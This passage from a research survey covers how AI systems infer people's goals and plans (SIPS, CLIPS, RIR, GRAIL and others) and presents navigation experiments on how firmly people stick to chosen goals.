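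This works only if at least one guess predicted the turn. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the program copies them and discards the lighter ones, which can eliminate the true goal too early. An optional repair step brings goals back by either proposing a new goal close to the player's current position or replanning from the point where a guess's plan diverged from the observed moves. SIPS needs this step for badly mistaken plans, including those in the next two examples.

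The program extends its plans only as the player moves, so it never has to work out a full route to every gem in advance. Vikash Mansinghka, one of its designers, said in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer people's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

### A wrong turn

In one puzzle, the red gem needs no key, the yellow gem needs one and the blue gem needs two. The player wants the blue gem.

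Her first moves are compatible with all three gems, so SIPS's inference remains uncertain. When she picks up a key, which she would not need for the red gem, yellow becomes the most probable goal. She then walks past a second key and unlocks the first door. Someone who had planned the whole route to the blue gem would have taken both keys, so yellow becomes even more probable. Blue remains possible, because a short search for the blue gem can also produce a plan that goes through the first door and stops. At about the eighteenth move, she goes back for the second key. A new search for the blue gem would send her that way, because the second door is locked, but a search for the yellow gem probably would not, so SIPS now infers that her goal is most likely the blue gem.

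Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL). Their version of BIRL calculates the value of every action for every goal, then applies the softmax rule from the standard model. It still gave yellow a high probability after the player had turned back, because it treats each backward step as a separate small slip, and small slips are quite likely.

A simplified example with invented distances shows how weak the evidence from one backward step is. In the BIRL version used for this puzzle, a gem is worth 1, less 10% for each step needed to reach it, and β is 5. Suppose the player can only go forward or back, the yellow gem is 6 steps ahead of her, and the blue gem is 20 steps away by way of the key behind her. If she wants yellow, going forward is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and going back is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so she goes back with a probability of 0.36. If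 she wants blue, both moves are worth little because the gem is far away, and she goes back with a probability of 0.53. One step back multiplies the odds of blue by only about 1.5. An observer who had put yellow at 90% and blue at 10% would have to see seven backward steps before favouring blue.

Increasing β would make each backward step weigh more heavily. But it would also make the player's earlier steps past the key weigh more heavily against blue, so the observer would have more evidence to overcome.

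In a second puzzle, the player makes the blue gem permanently unreachable. She has one key and needs more to get the gem, but she ignores two other keys and uses hers on the first door that guards it. SIPS favours blue as soon as she turns towards that door, and still does after the gem is out of reach. BIRL favours red throughout. A third method, plan recognition as planning, measures how much longer the player's route has become than the best route to each gem. Once she has used her key, it gives all three gems the same probability, because it assumes that a route to the goal always exists.

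### Accuracy and speed in 2020

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used four types of problem. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. In Block Words, the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers. The fourth was Doors, Keys & Gems.

They ran two versions of BIRL. The plain version sampled situations at random to estimate their values. The assisted version sampled them from the routes the players were going to take, which no live observer could know. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the moves, and the average time per move.

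| Problem | SIPS | Plain BIRL | Assisted BIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 67%; 2.6 s | 33%, 92%; 0.2 s | 42%, 86%; 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74%; 0.9 s | 33%, 33%; 154 s | 44%, 80%; 7 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 78%, 91%; 4.2 s | 42%, 56%; 64 s | 73%, 96%; 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 65%, 87%; 28 s | 5%, 5%; 1,069 s | 94%, 100%; 6 s |

Plain BIRL did no better than chance in two of the problems, where it had not finished estimating the values. This is unsurprising for Intrusion Detection, which has around 10³⁰ possible situations. These results show how much computation it takes to plan everything in advance. They don't show that noisy action is a bad model of behaviour, because assisted BIRL was more accurate than SIPS on every problem after three quarters of the moves. After one quarter of the moves, SIPS was more accurate on three of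 the four problems, which matters for an assistant that has to act early.

The running times are only a rough guide, since the two methods ran in different programming languages on different computers. The number of situations examined is a fairer measure. On Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS examined about 2,100 situations and plain BIRL about 250,000.

Plan recognition as planning was generally the most accurate method. For players who planned imperfectly, it ranked the right gem first 83% of the time after three quarters of the moves, compared with 70% for SIPS. However, it took up to 30 times as much computation per move. It also cannot handle permanent failures, which were impossible in most of the problems.

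The test with imperfect players also favoured SIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the players' moves with the same planner and settings that SIPS assumes. As a check, they asked five people to solve 30 problems each. After three quarters of a person's moves, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words. With simulated players who planned perfectly, it scored 80% on both. SIPS can evidently infer people's goals from their moves, but because it scored similarly on perfect planners, the test can't show whether people plan the way SIPS assumes.

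The speeds in the table are out of date. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* reports that later versions process 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor.

### Comparisons with human observers

The 2020 paper also compared the system's inferences with people's. In a pilot study, participants watched ten players in Doors, Keys & Gems, six of whom made notable mistakes, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with assisted BIRL. The study was very small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

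In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran larger experiments and extended the model to cover two more kinds of mistake. A player may slip, for instance by dropping a block in the wrong place, or become confused about her goal, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer". The extended model represents slips as occasional random actions. For confusion, it keeps both the original goal and a temporary, distorted version of it, with a fixed chance of switching between them at each step.

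A single odd move can have several explanations. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without her keys. If she turns back after one step, an observer might call it a slip, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, a bad plan is more likely. Their experiments included both kinds of mistake.

In Doors, Keys & Gems, the average judgements of the 18 participants analysed correlated at 0.87 with the extended model. In one puzzle, a player wasted a key and locked the red gem out of reach. Participants recognised her goal as soon as she opened the first door, but the standard softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem because it was the only one she could still reach without a key. For players who had merely slipped, however, the softmax model did slightly better than the extended one.

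In Block Words, with 27 participants, the correlation was 0.86. When a player stacked "paer", people correctly guessed "pear", but the softmax model gave "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. The softmax model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans in this experiment, which Alanqary and colleagues suggest is because players had to undo only one or two moves, and mistakes that short look much like slips. Modeling limited planning therefore improves the inference mainly when a mistake lasts long enough to distinguish from noise.

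These results concern how people interpret a simulated player, and the best-fitting settings do not estimate how often people make mistakes. In Block Words, the best-fitting probability of switching between the true and distorted goals was 0.2 at each step. A real speller who switched at that rate would have the wrong spelling in mind about half the time.

### Hundreds of possible goals

SIPS started with a short list of possible goals, which someone watching a friend in a kitchen doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, extended the method to a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. There were between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks.

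The program suggests goals from the sub-goals a player has already reached, which in this game are partial words. If the player puts "i" on top of "nk", statistics about which letters tend to occur together suggest "pink". The program then checks each suggestion against her moves. If she next puts "t" on top of the "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because she would have to move the "t" again to reach the "p". When the last tower doesn't look like part of a word, the program uses a hand-written rule to check whether she moved a block to get at one underneath.

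One hundred American adults typed in their guesses as they watched. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the overlap between these guesses and each model's probabilities, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If people split their guesses evenly between "take" and "make" and a model chose only "take", the overlap would be 0.33. The measured overlap was 0.33 to 0.36 for the new method, 0.31 for exact inference over every word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for suggestions without the check. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44. The new method's lead was small, but it tracked far fewer words than exact inference, and it matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time.

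The 2024 model handles more goals, but its player is less like Bratman's planner. She acts noisily again and no longer follows a stored sequence of moves to the end. She estimates how far each available move would leave her from the goal, then picks one by the softmax rule. Every one or two moves, she searches again to improve her estimates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also found that a simpler, less informed search matched people's guesses slightly better than A*, and suggest that observers may not model other people's searches in detail when there are many possible goals.

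*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also use softmax action and leave out the stored partial plan. Other work has kept the idea of limited planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models a demonstrator whose planning is limited in choosing both tasks and movements, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses a model of a resource-bounded agent to design better search methods for planning programs. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have also built SIPS into an assistant that follows spoken or written instructions, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

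### How far the plans resemble intentions

In the 2020 version, a player with a partial plan has worked out every move up to a certain point and nothing after it. SIPS therefore cannot represent a plan in which a later step is fixed while an earlier one is still open, as when the traveller with plans for Lisbon books her flight home before choosing a hotel.

The plans are also stable, because the player does not replan at every step. This fits Bratman's first reason for having intentions, which is that they save thought. But the rule for replanning is crude, because any unexpected change triggers a new search, whether or not it matters to the plan. If the traveller followed this rule, she would rethink her route to the hotel because a café she never meant to visit had closed. Without an unexpected change, she would keep to her plan until it ran out, even if a better route had been there all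 along. In the 2020 simulations, players following this rule never met a surprise, because they always carried out the planned action and their surroundings changed only when they acted.

The plans are flat lists of moves. A plan to fetch a key, open a door and take a gem does not record that the key is for the door. SIPS can still infer that the gem is the goal when an agent fetches the key, because its searches tend to fetch keys that help to reach the goal. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described the flat plans as a limitation and proposed representing hierarchies of goals as grammars or programs. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* has since taken a step towards this by inferring a demonstrator's intent as a short computer program that can contain sub-goals and rules about their order.

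Very little of the structure is learned. The designers supplied the rules of each puzzle, the estimate of distance and the idea of a limited search. In the 2021 and 2024 studies, they fitted a few parameters to observers' judgements, and the 2024 system also took its word statistics from existing text.

The largest gap is that the player's goal stays the same from beginning to end. The model includes no conflicting desires, so it cannot represent how she came to choose the blue gem over the yellow one. The modelled player also cannot give up. After locking the blue gem out of reach, she keeps aiming for it, which Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment. A real player might well settle for the yellow gem, but SIPS would have to treat her walk towards it as an odd plan for getting the blue gem, or infer that she had wanted the yellow one from the start. The 2021 version lets the goal change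 only through confusion, which can end only with a return to the original goal.

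## Inferring the plan behind an instruction or a demonstration

People asking for help leave out whatever they expect the listener to work out from what they are doing. A demonstration shows how someone did a task in one setting, but not which parts of the demonstration mattered. Several recent systems fill these gaps by inferring what the person is trying to do, and they differ in how much of the person's plan they represent.

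### From a request back to a plan

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, designed a robot that watches a person tidy a room and then receives one request from her. They assume that her plan is a set of conditions she wants to make true, such as every book being in a box, and that she works through them one at a time. When she asks for help, she picks one of the remaining conditions as the sub-goal, chooses a task for the robot that would bring it closer, and puts that task into words. The robot hears only the words and has to infer the task, the sub-goal and the plan behind them.

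In one of their examples, the person takes a document from a cabinet, puts it in a box on the sofa and says, "Please give me the dusty one." The room contains more than twenty dusty objects. The three layers narrow them down as follows:

- **Plan:** her actions fit a goal that the designers call boxing books up for storage, which requires all the paper products of one kind to be in a box.
- **Sub-goal:** every document is in the box. This plan has only one condition, but storing the groceries has four, one for each kind of food that has to go in the refrigerator.
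- **Task:** two documents are still outside the box, and only one of them is dusty, so the robot should hand her that one.

A person's choice of words can also help a robot infer which object she wants. Suppose a book and a coat are on the sofa, and either would help her. There are other books all over the room, but no other coats. If she asks the robot to "pass that from the sofa", she probably means the book, because she could have identified the coat just by naming it.

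The system is a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Wan and colleagues trained it on examples labelled with the correct task and, in one version, the correct sub-goal. Their account of where requests come from includes the full set of conditions. But they considered it usually intractable to recover the whole plan, so the robot infers at most the one condition that matters for the request.

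They tested the system on HandMeThat, a simulated household described in text, where a robot must interpret requests at four levels of ambiguity. At level 1 the request is unambiguous. At level 2 the person's earlier actions make its meaning clear, and at level 3 the robot must also consider why she chose those words. At level 4 the robot cannot determine what she wants from the available information, as when any fruit would complete a picnic but she wants a particular one. The table shows how often each method succeeded with a single attempt.

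| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Rule: she wants more of what she has been handling | 100% | 64% | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with detailed prompts | 82% | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, naming the object she wants first | 80% | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| Small network, straight to actions | 78% | 55% | 36% | 38% |
| Small network, task first | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
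| Small network, sub-goal and then task | 72% | 74% | 52% | 51% |

Inferring the robot's task first helped the small network at every level. Adding the person's sub-goal helped only at level 4 and lowered the network's score by 17 percentage points at level 1, where the robot did not need it. Averaged over the four levels, the version without the sub-goal did slightly better, at 64.5% compared with 62.3%. The experiment therefore supports an explicit step for inferring the robot's task more strongly than one for inferring the person's own sub-goal.

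The network beat people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned from training examples what these simulated people tend to ask for. Success depends heavily on knowing such regularities. For example, GPT-4 Turbo fetched a radish for someone making soup, which was a reasonable guess but wrong because the simulated goals do not connect radishes with soup. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current language models.

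### Combining words with actions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treated the same problem as Bayesian inference in the assistant they built on SIPS, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS keeps a probability for every possible goal. It models the person as working out a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carrying out her own part, and occasionally mentioning a few of the steps. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use the observed words to describe those steps. In simplified form,

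P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | joint plan) × P(words | joint plan).

CLIPS does not use its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it has stood still so far, treating that inaction as part of her joint plan would lead it to infer wrongly that she had chosen a goal she needed no help with.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals. In one test problem, a player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. Only Door 3 leads to both the blue and the green gem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blue gem has a probability of 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. If Door 2 would leave the player 8 steps from the blue gem and 20 from the green one, its expected cost is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8 steps. If Door 3 would leave her 10 steps from either, its expected cost is 10 steps. The assistant should unlock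 Door 3, even though Door 2 is better for the more likely gem.

CLIPS can also do more than the person asked. When a player who needs two red keys asks for one, CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated household, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems with four gems. On average, CLIPS gave the true gem a probability of 0.74. It gave 0.55 when using only the words and 0.31 when using only the actions, little better than the 0.25 expected by chance. In 25 household problems, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. Assistants that interpreted the words literally took about one and a half times as many steps as CLIPS to achieve the person's goal. In the gem problems, CLIPS's inferences about goals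 correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 100 American adults, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96.

But the person receiving help was simulated and followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which would be impractical in an ordinary home. It represents a plan as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in any situation the person might face. A policy leaves no steps undecided and contains no sub-goals, and the goal behind it never changes. Wan and colleagues' robot can identify a sub-goal, but it acts on a single best guess, whereas CLIPS can choose an action that is safe under several guesses.

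### Programs that explain a demonstration

The system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (RIR) learns from demonstrations without instructions. In one task, the intent is to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. RIR represents a guess about this intent as a Python program. In a kitchen with a spatula and a brush, the program has a planner put the spatula in the pot and then the brush, keeping both upright. In another kitchen, the same program would pick out whatever utensils were there and sort them by size.

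The planner accepts three kinds of instruction: achieve a state, complete several parts in order, or maintain a condition during a part. A part can have parts of its own. The program can also make the task depend on the scene. In one test, the circles belong in the top right corner if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes belong there if it doesn't.

A vision-language model writes several candidate programs after one or three demonstrations. A planner with limited search then scores them. A candidate must fit what the demonstrator did, and her strategy should look sensible compared with other ways of doing the same task. A detour therefore counts as evidence for a sub-goal only if she could have taken a more direct route.

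To compare strategies, RIR samples many ways of carrying out each one and calculates

F = −(1/β) · log(average of exp(−β · cost)),

where failed attempts add zero to the average and a lower F is better. Suppose one strategy succeeds in only one of ten attempts, at a cost of 5, while another succeeds every time at a cost of 6. With β = 1, the first has an F of 7.3 and the second an F of 6. RIR treats the second as the more sensible choice, although the cheapest single attempt used the first.

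A program also scores higher if it explains details that would otherwise be a coincidence. Suppose a demonstrator keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, which may or may not be intentional. If only one in twenty otherwise plausible ways of moving the mug would keep it upright, a program that requires the mug to stay upright gains a factor of about 20 over one that doesn't. RIR returns the scores to the vision-language model, which revises its candidates, and the process repeats.

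The first tests used 35 tasks in which an agent slides shapes around a table. RIR had to perform each task with new objects and layouts. The comparison system used the same kind of language model but no planner to score its guesses.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Including counting, filtering and conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |

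RIR's best guess after three demonstrations matched the true intent more often than people's guesses after one. People were more accurate than RIR when both saw the same number of demonstrations.

On a real robot arm, RIR recovered the intent in three of four long tidying tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Ignoring physical errors such as dropped objects, its plans for new scenes would have achieved the demonstrator's aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Removing the planner's scores reduced the three-demonstration rate to 10%. A version that also left the reconstructed scene out of the language model's prompt did better than 10%. RIR's reported lead over the alternatives after three demonstrations is 28 percentage points.

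Of the systems that learn from behaviour, RIR comes closest to representing a plan as a tree, like the earlier plan for a pasta dinner. Its designers supplied the planner and the building blocks, but it learns how to combine them. However, the programs describe finished tasks. If a demonstrator has decided to tidy the utensils but not in what order, she has a partial plan that these programs don't capture. They also don't record whether she would have kept to the task if something better had come up.

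### A separate policy for each goal

RIR relies on demonstrators acting fairly sensibly. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) drops this assumption and learns how a person pursues each goal. In the paper's example, someone leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or her workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but she always chooses the one that starts north, through a park. If she sets off east, a method that considers only efficiency rates both destinations equally likely, while a method that has learned from her earlier trips rates the workplace as more likely.

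GRAIL trains a separate policy on demonstrations of each candidate goal. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, each policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from her current situation. Given the start of a new path, GRAIL compares the person's actions with those each policy predicts, and selects the goal for which the average squared difference is smallest.

In a small simulated maze with two goals and a bias like the walker's, GRAIL identified every goal correctly after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. A method based on reinforcement learning did no better than chance, but it had no way to learn the bias. In another test, demonstrators made needless turns before every move. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the version of GRAIL that uses behavioural cloning had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the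 reinforcement-learning method. When demonstrators took the shortest path, the cloning version scored 0.79 and the reinforcement-learning method 0.87, but another version of GRAIL scored 0.92. Cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal, and the reinforcement-learning method took about 300.

All the behaviour in these tests was synthetic, and the demonstrators had the same quirks in training and testing. Elhadad and colleagues note that GRAIL needs a fixed list of goals, with demonstrations of each, and that they did not test it in environments that work differently from those in training.

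GRAIL recognises imperfect behaviour better, but it loses almost all the structure in a plan. A policy can predict that the walker will go through the park without representing why. She may want to see the park on her way, or she may just be used to that route. An assistant can name her destination without knowing which is true, but it needs to know in order to help her when the park is closed. If visiting a park is one of her sub-goals, the assistant should suggest another park. If she goes that way out of habit, any route to the store will do. GRAIL also learns a repeated mistake as part of how she pursues the goal, so it can recognise the goal but can't offer her a better plan.

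### Words, intention or desire

These systems let an assistant guess what someone is trying to do, but it still has to decide whether to follow the person's request or serve the goal behind it. Suppose the traveller chose Lisbon because she wanted a quiet week by the sea. In April the city announces a music festival for the same week. She carries on planning and asks her assistant to book the cheapest room by the river, which overlooks the festival's main stage.

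Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to book a particular room for a week in Lisbon. If the assistant follows her words literally, it books that room. If it serves her intention to spend the week in Lisbon, it finds her a room in the city where she can sleep. If it serves the desire behind that intention, it might book a room in a quiet village further down the coast.

If the assistant follows her words, she can predict what it will do and correct it if she doesn't like the result. She may also know something the assistant does not, such as that she has come round to the idea of a festival. However, instructions often leave it unclear what to do, as with the dusty document, and following them too closely can be unhelpful, as when the player who needed two keys asked for one.

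When a user asks an assistant to "book a hotel", she doesn't say which one, and the assistant needs to know why. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) draws on Bratman to distinguish three possible reasons. If any decent hotel would satisfy her, the assistant can choose one. If she has a particular hotel in mind but hasn't named it, the assistant should ask or check its guess. If she will know what she wants only when she sees it, the assistant should show her some options. In this last case, she has a partial plan that she fills in with the assistant's help.

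Bratman's account of what intentions are for supports serving the traveller's intention. She has arranged her leave and her sister's visit around Lisbon, and a room in a distant village would disrupt both. She has also already chosen between conflicting desires, so an assistant that acts on her decision does not have to choose for her. But her plan may outlast the reason for it, and experiments with collection games have found that people sometimes persist with a goal that is no longer worthwhile. In that case, efficient help can make things worse by getting her a non-refundable room sooner.

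The case for serving her desire is that Lisbon was only a means to a quiet week. Even Bratman thinks she should normally reconsider once she can plainly see that changing course would be better for her. One of his two reasons for sticking to plans is that rethinking takes the traveller time and attention. An assistant weakens this reason, because a machine could compare a hundred seaside towns overnight. His other reason, coordination with other people, still holds.

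Desires are harder to serve than this suggests. The traveller wants to save money and see her sister as well as have quiet, so an assistant that books the village has decided for her how much each matters. Her actions after choosing Lisbon are also poor evidence of what she would choose now. And an assistant can change what people want. Ram and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly accept a system's suggestions may come to believe the ideas were their own.

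The most defensible approach is for the assistant to interpret her words in light of her intention and normally act on that intention. Her desire gives it a reason to speak up before it does anything she can't easily reverse, so it should mention the festival and the village before it pays for a room. Her answer will show whether she missed the news or heard it and kept to her plan. If she confirms Lisbon, the assistant should find her a quiet room and drop the subject unless something important changes.

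This approach requires an assistant that can ask questions, which CLIPS cannot do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to future work, because choosing a useful question would require the assistant to plan ahead for what it might learn from the answer.

### How sure the assistant is and how committed the person is

When the assistant should speak up depends partly on how confident it is that it has understood the traveller and partly on how committed she is to her plan. Ram and colleagues point out that one can be high when the other is low. A system may be almost certain about an intention that someone is only trying out, and two people with equally clear intentions may differ greatly in how firmly they hold them.

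A review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work, such as writing, coding and design, found that the overwhelming majority of systems did not distinguish a desire, which a system may weigh against other things or set aside, from an intention, which it should carry out. These systems acted on whatever the user communicated. One system in the review, GUM, observes how people use their computers to infer what they want, and revises its confidence in each inference as it sees more. This confidence does not measure how committed the person is to what they want.

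The review relied on published descriptions of the systems, and for most papers only one of two researchers did the classification. It does not cover household robots or goal recognition in general, but the four systems in this section follow the same pattern. Each infers which goal or task someone has in mind, but none estimates how firmly that person holds it.

Ram and colleagues suggest that an assistant might offer a preview when an intention is likely but weakly held, and act when the person is strongly committed. The traveller's case extends this to an assistant that is unsure what she means:

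| | She is only considering Lisbon | She has settled on Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is confident about what she means | Show her fares, or hold one she can cancel | Book the flight |
| The assistant is unsure what she means | Show her several kinds of trip | Ask about the unclear detail, then book |

An assistant that records only its confidence cannot tell whether someone is considering a trip or has already decided to take it, so it will either book trips too early or keep asking for confirmation after the person has decided.

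A model could represent commitment by recording how much better an alternative must look before the person would want to reconsider. This threshold could differ for each part of a plan. Suppose the traveller would reconsider the choice of city only for a gain of 2 units, but the choice of hotel for a gain of 0.2. The assistant should then not mention a trip to Seville that is better by 1 unit, but should mention a Lisbon hotel that is better by 0.5. Wan and colleagues' model could have a separate threshold for each condition in the plan, and an RIR program could have one for each of its parts.

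The assistant could ask people for these levels. Ram and colleagues propose letting people mark an intention as provisional, or commit to some aspects of it and leave others open. The assistant could also try to learn the levels from the offers people turn down, but this is less reliable, since someone who ignores a cheap fare to Seville may prefer Lisbon or have already paid for her flight.

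## Navigation experiments on whether people stick to a chosen goal

An assistant needs to estimate how firmly people hold their intentions only if people keep to a plan after something better comes along. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for this tendency by having people steer a figure around a small grid. The set-up resembles the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves midway between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In the experiments, two restaurants replace the hay.

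### Two restaurants and a model for comparison

The grid was 15 by 15 squares. Participants used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure to either restaurant as quickly and in as few steps as possible. The experimenters promised a bonus for efficient play and did not mention intentions or commitment. Sticking to an early choice earned participants nothing, and in some tests it required extra steps. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that people who commit to a restaurant even when it hurts their performance must be doing so spontaneously.

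The comparison model is a noisy reward-maximiser run on the same maps. It is an MDP with a reward at each restaurant and softmax noise, and it keeps no record of which restaurant it was approaching. When two moves have the same expected reward, it picks each equally often at any noise level. The experiments centre on moments when this model would choose evenly between moves or change course, while a person with a settled intention might carry on.

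### Goal perseverance

In the first experiment, fifty students at Zhejiang University in China played ten rounds. They were told that each step had a 10% chance of a drift, which would move the figure into a neighbouring square they had not chosen. In the first nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, when the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure in the opposite direction.

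Suppose the player is six steps from each restaurant and moves left, but the drift puts her one square to the right of where she was. The left-hand restaurant is now seven steps away and the right-hand one five. If she still heads for the left-hand restaurant, she walks two steps further than she needs to. Nothing in the model favors this, because the choice is the same as if the round had started in her new position.

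Of the 50 students, 35 went to the restaurant they had first moved towards, compared with none of the 50 simulated players. Cheng and colleagues call this sticking with the first choice "goal perseverance". A few random drifts in earlier rounds happened to have similar effects. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases and the model did in 26 of 52. When it left the first choice further away, people kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the model did in none of 10.

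A comparison with zero is a weak test, because people also make careless moves that have nothing to do with commitment. A later experiment in the same study can be used to estimate roughly how often. The curve Cheng and colleagues fitted to its results implies that, without any bias, people would choose a target two steps further away about a quarter of the time. That is far below 70%, although the two games differ.

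The result counts against models in which both rewards influence every step, but not against all inverse planning. Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal version assumes that each player wanted one restaurant throughout, so it would predict that all 50 players return to their first choice. Only 35 did. The other 15 may have made a mistake, lost their resolve or sensibly replanned, and one engineered drift per person is not enough to tell which.

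Players who took more steps before revealing which restaurant they wanted were more likely to end up there, with each extra step raising the odds by about 22%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that commitment grows with deliberation. But players who revealed their choice later were usually closer to both restaurants by then, so nearness to the goal could also explain the pattern.

### Self-binding and commitment avoidance

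In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song and get home alive, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. Bratman regarded this kind of self-binding as a special case rather than an ordinary part of having an intention. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people bind themselves in a similar way on a routine journey.

Barriers on the map created crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other left both within reach. A player who wanted the first restaurant could get there equally fast by either path, so the model should take each path about half the time. The occasional random drifts, if they make any difference, favour the second path, because a player who drifts off course there can switch to whichever restaurant is now nearer.

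Twenty students each played 240 rounds with such crossroads, along with other maps that disguised the purpose. The number of steps before the crossroad varied from zero to six. Cheng and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 61 participants, 31 saw the same kind of crossroads. The other 30 saw maps with identical barriers, but with each restaurant moved slightly so that people could still reach either one whichever path they took. The table shows how often people took the path that led to one restaurant, or the matching path on the altered maps.

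| Steps before the crossroad | Students | Online participants | Online, both paths open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested | not tested |

After a few steps, people preferred the path that closed off the other restaurant. This preference disappeared on the altered maps, where the path no longer closed anything off, so the shape of the barriers cannot explain it. The model showed no preference in any condition.

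When the choice came immediately, the online participants instead took the open path about two times in three. Cheng and colleagues call this commitment avoidance. The students' figures of 43% and 44% were in the same direction but not reliably different from 50%. A general preference for open or closed paths would not produce this reversal. People seem instead to keep their options open until they have chosen a goal, and then prefer a route that fits it.

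Self-binding was weaker among the online participants than among the students. The online maps had a new layout and each person played far fewer rounds, so the difference may have little to do with who took part.

The students' version ended with another engineered drift, which returned the player to a spot equally far from both restaurants. Going back to the first choice now required no extra travel, and 19 of 20 people did so, compared with 11 of 20 simulated players.

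### Temporal leap

In Bratman's account, a person with a partial plan can settle a later step before finishing the earlier ones. To test for this, Cheng and colleagues had twenty students play a game like Pac-Man, with two dots on an empty grid. When a player reached a dot, it vanished and a new one appeared elsewhere, so each round offered one old dot and one new one. Players who plan to take the second dot while still heading for the first already have a plan for the old dot when the new one appears. The model treats equally distant dots alike, because they offer the same reward for the same effort.

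*The development of commitment* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the adults' choices for comparison with children. When the dots were equally far away, players chose the old one 59.8% of the time. They also set off towards the old dot sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new one. Players still chose the old dot in 17% of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, compared with 4% for the new dot when it was five steps further away. Cheng and colleagues call this bias a temporal leap, because the player seems to commit to the next destination before reaching the current one.

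The old dot had another advantage, though. Players already knew where it was, but they had to notice and locate the new one. This might account for some of the 52-millisecond difference and, because the game rewards speed, some of the preference for the old dot. Zhai and colleagues argue that the bias cannot come from the effort of switching actions, since the new dot appears before the player has taken a step towards the old one. This timing rules out the effort of turning round as an explanation, but not the effort of discarding a route the player has already planned.

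### Five-year-olds and six-year-olds

Zhai and colleagues gave a shorter version of the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou, with stickers as rewards. The six-year-olds behaved much like adults, choosing the old dot in 56.6% of all rounds, compared with 56.5% for adults. They chose it in 58.4% of rounds with equal distances. The five-year-olds chose it in only 44.2% of all rounds and 41.6% of those with equal distances.

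The difference between the age groups is clearer than the younger children's preference for new dots. Across all rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the five-year-olds runs from 37% to 51%, so they may have had no preference.

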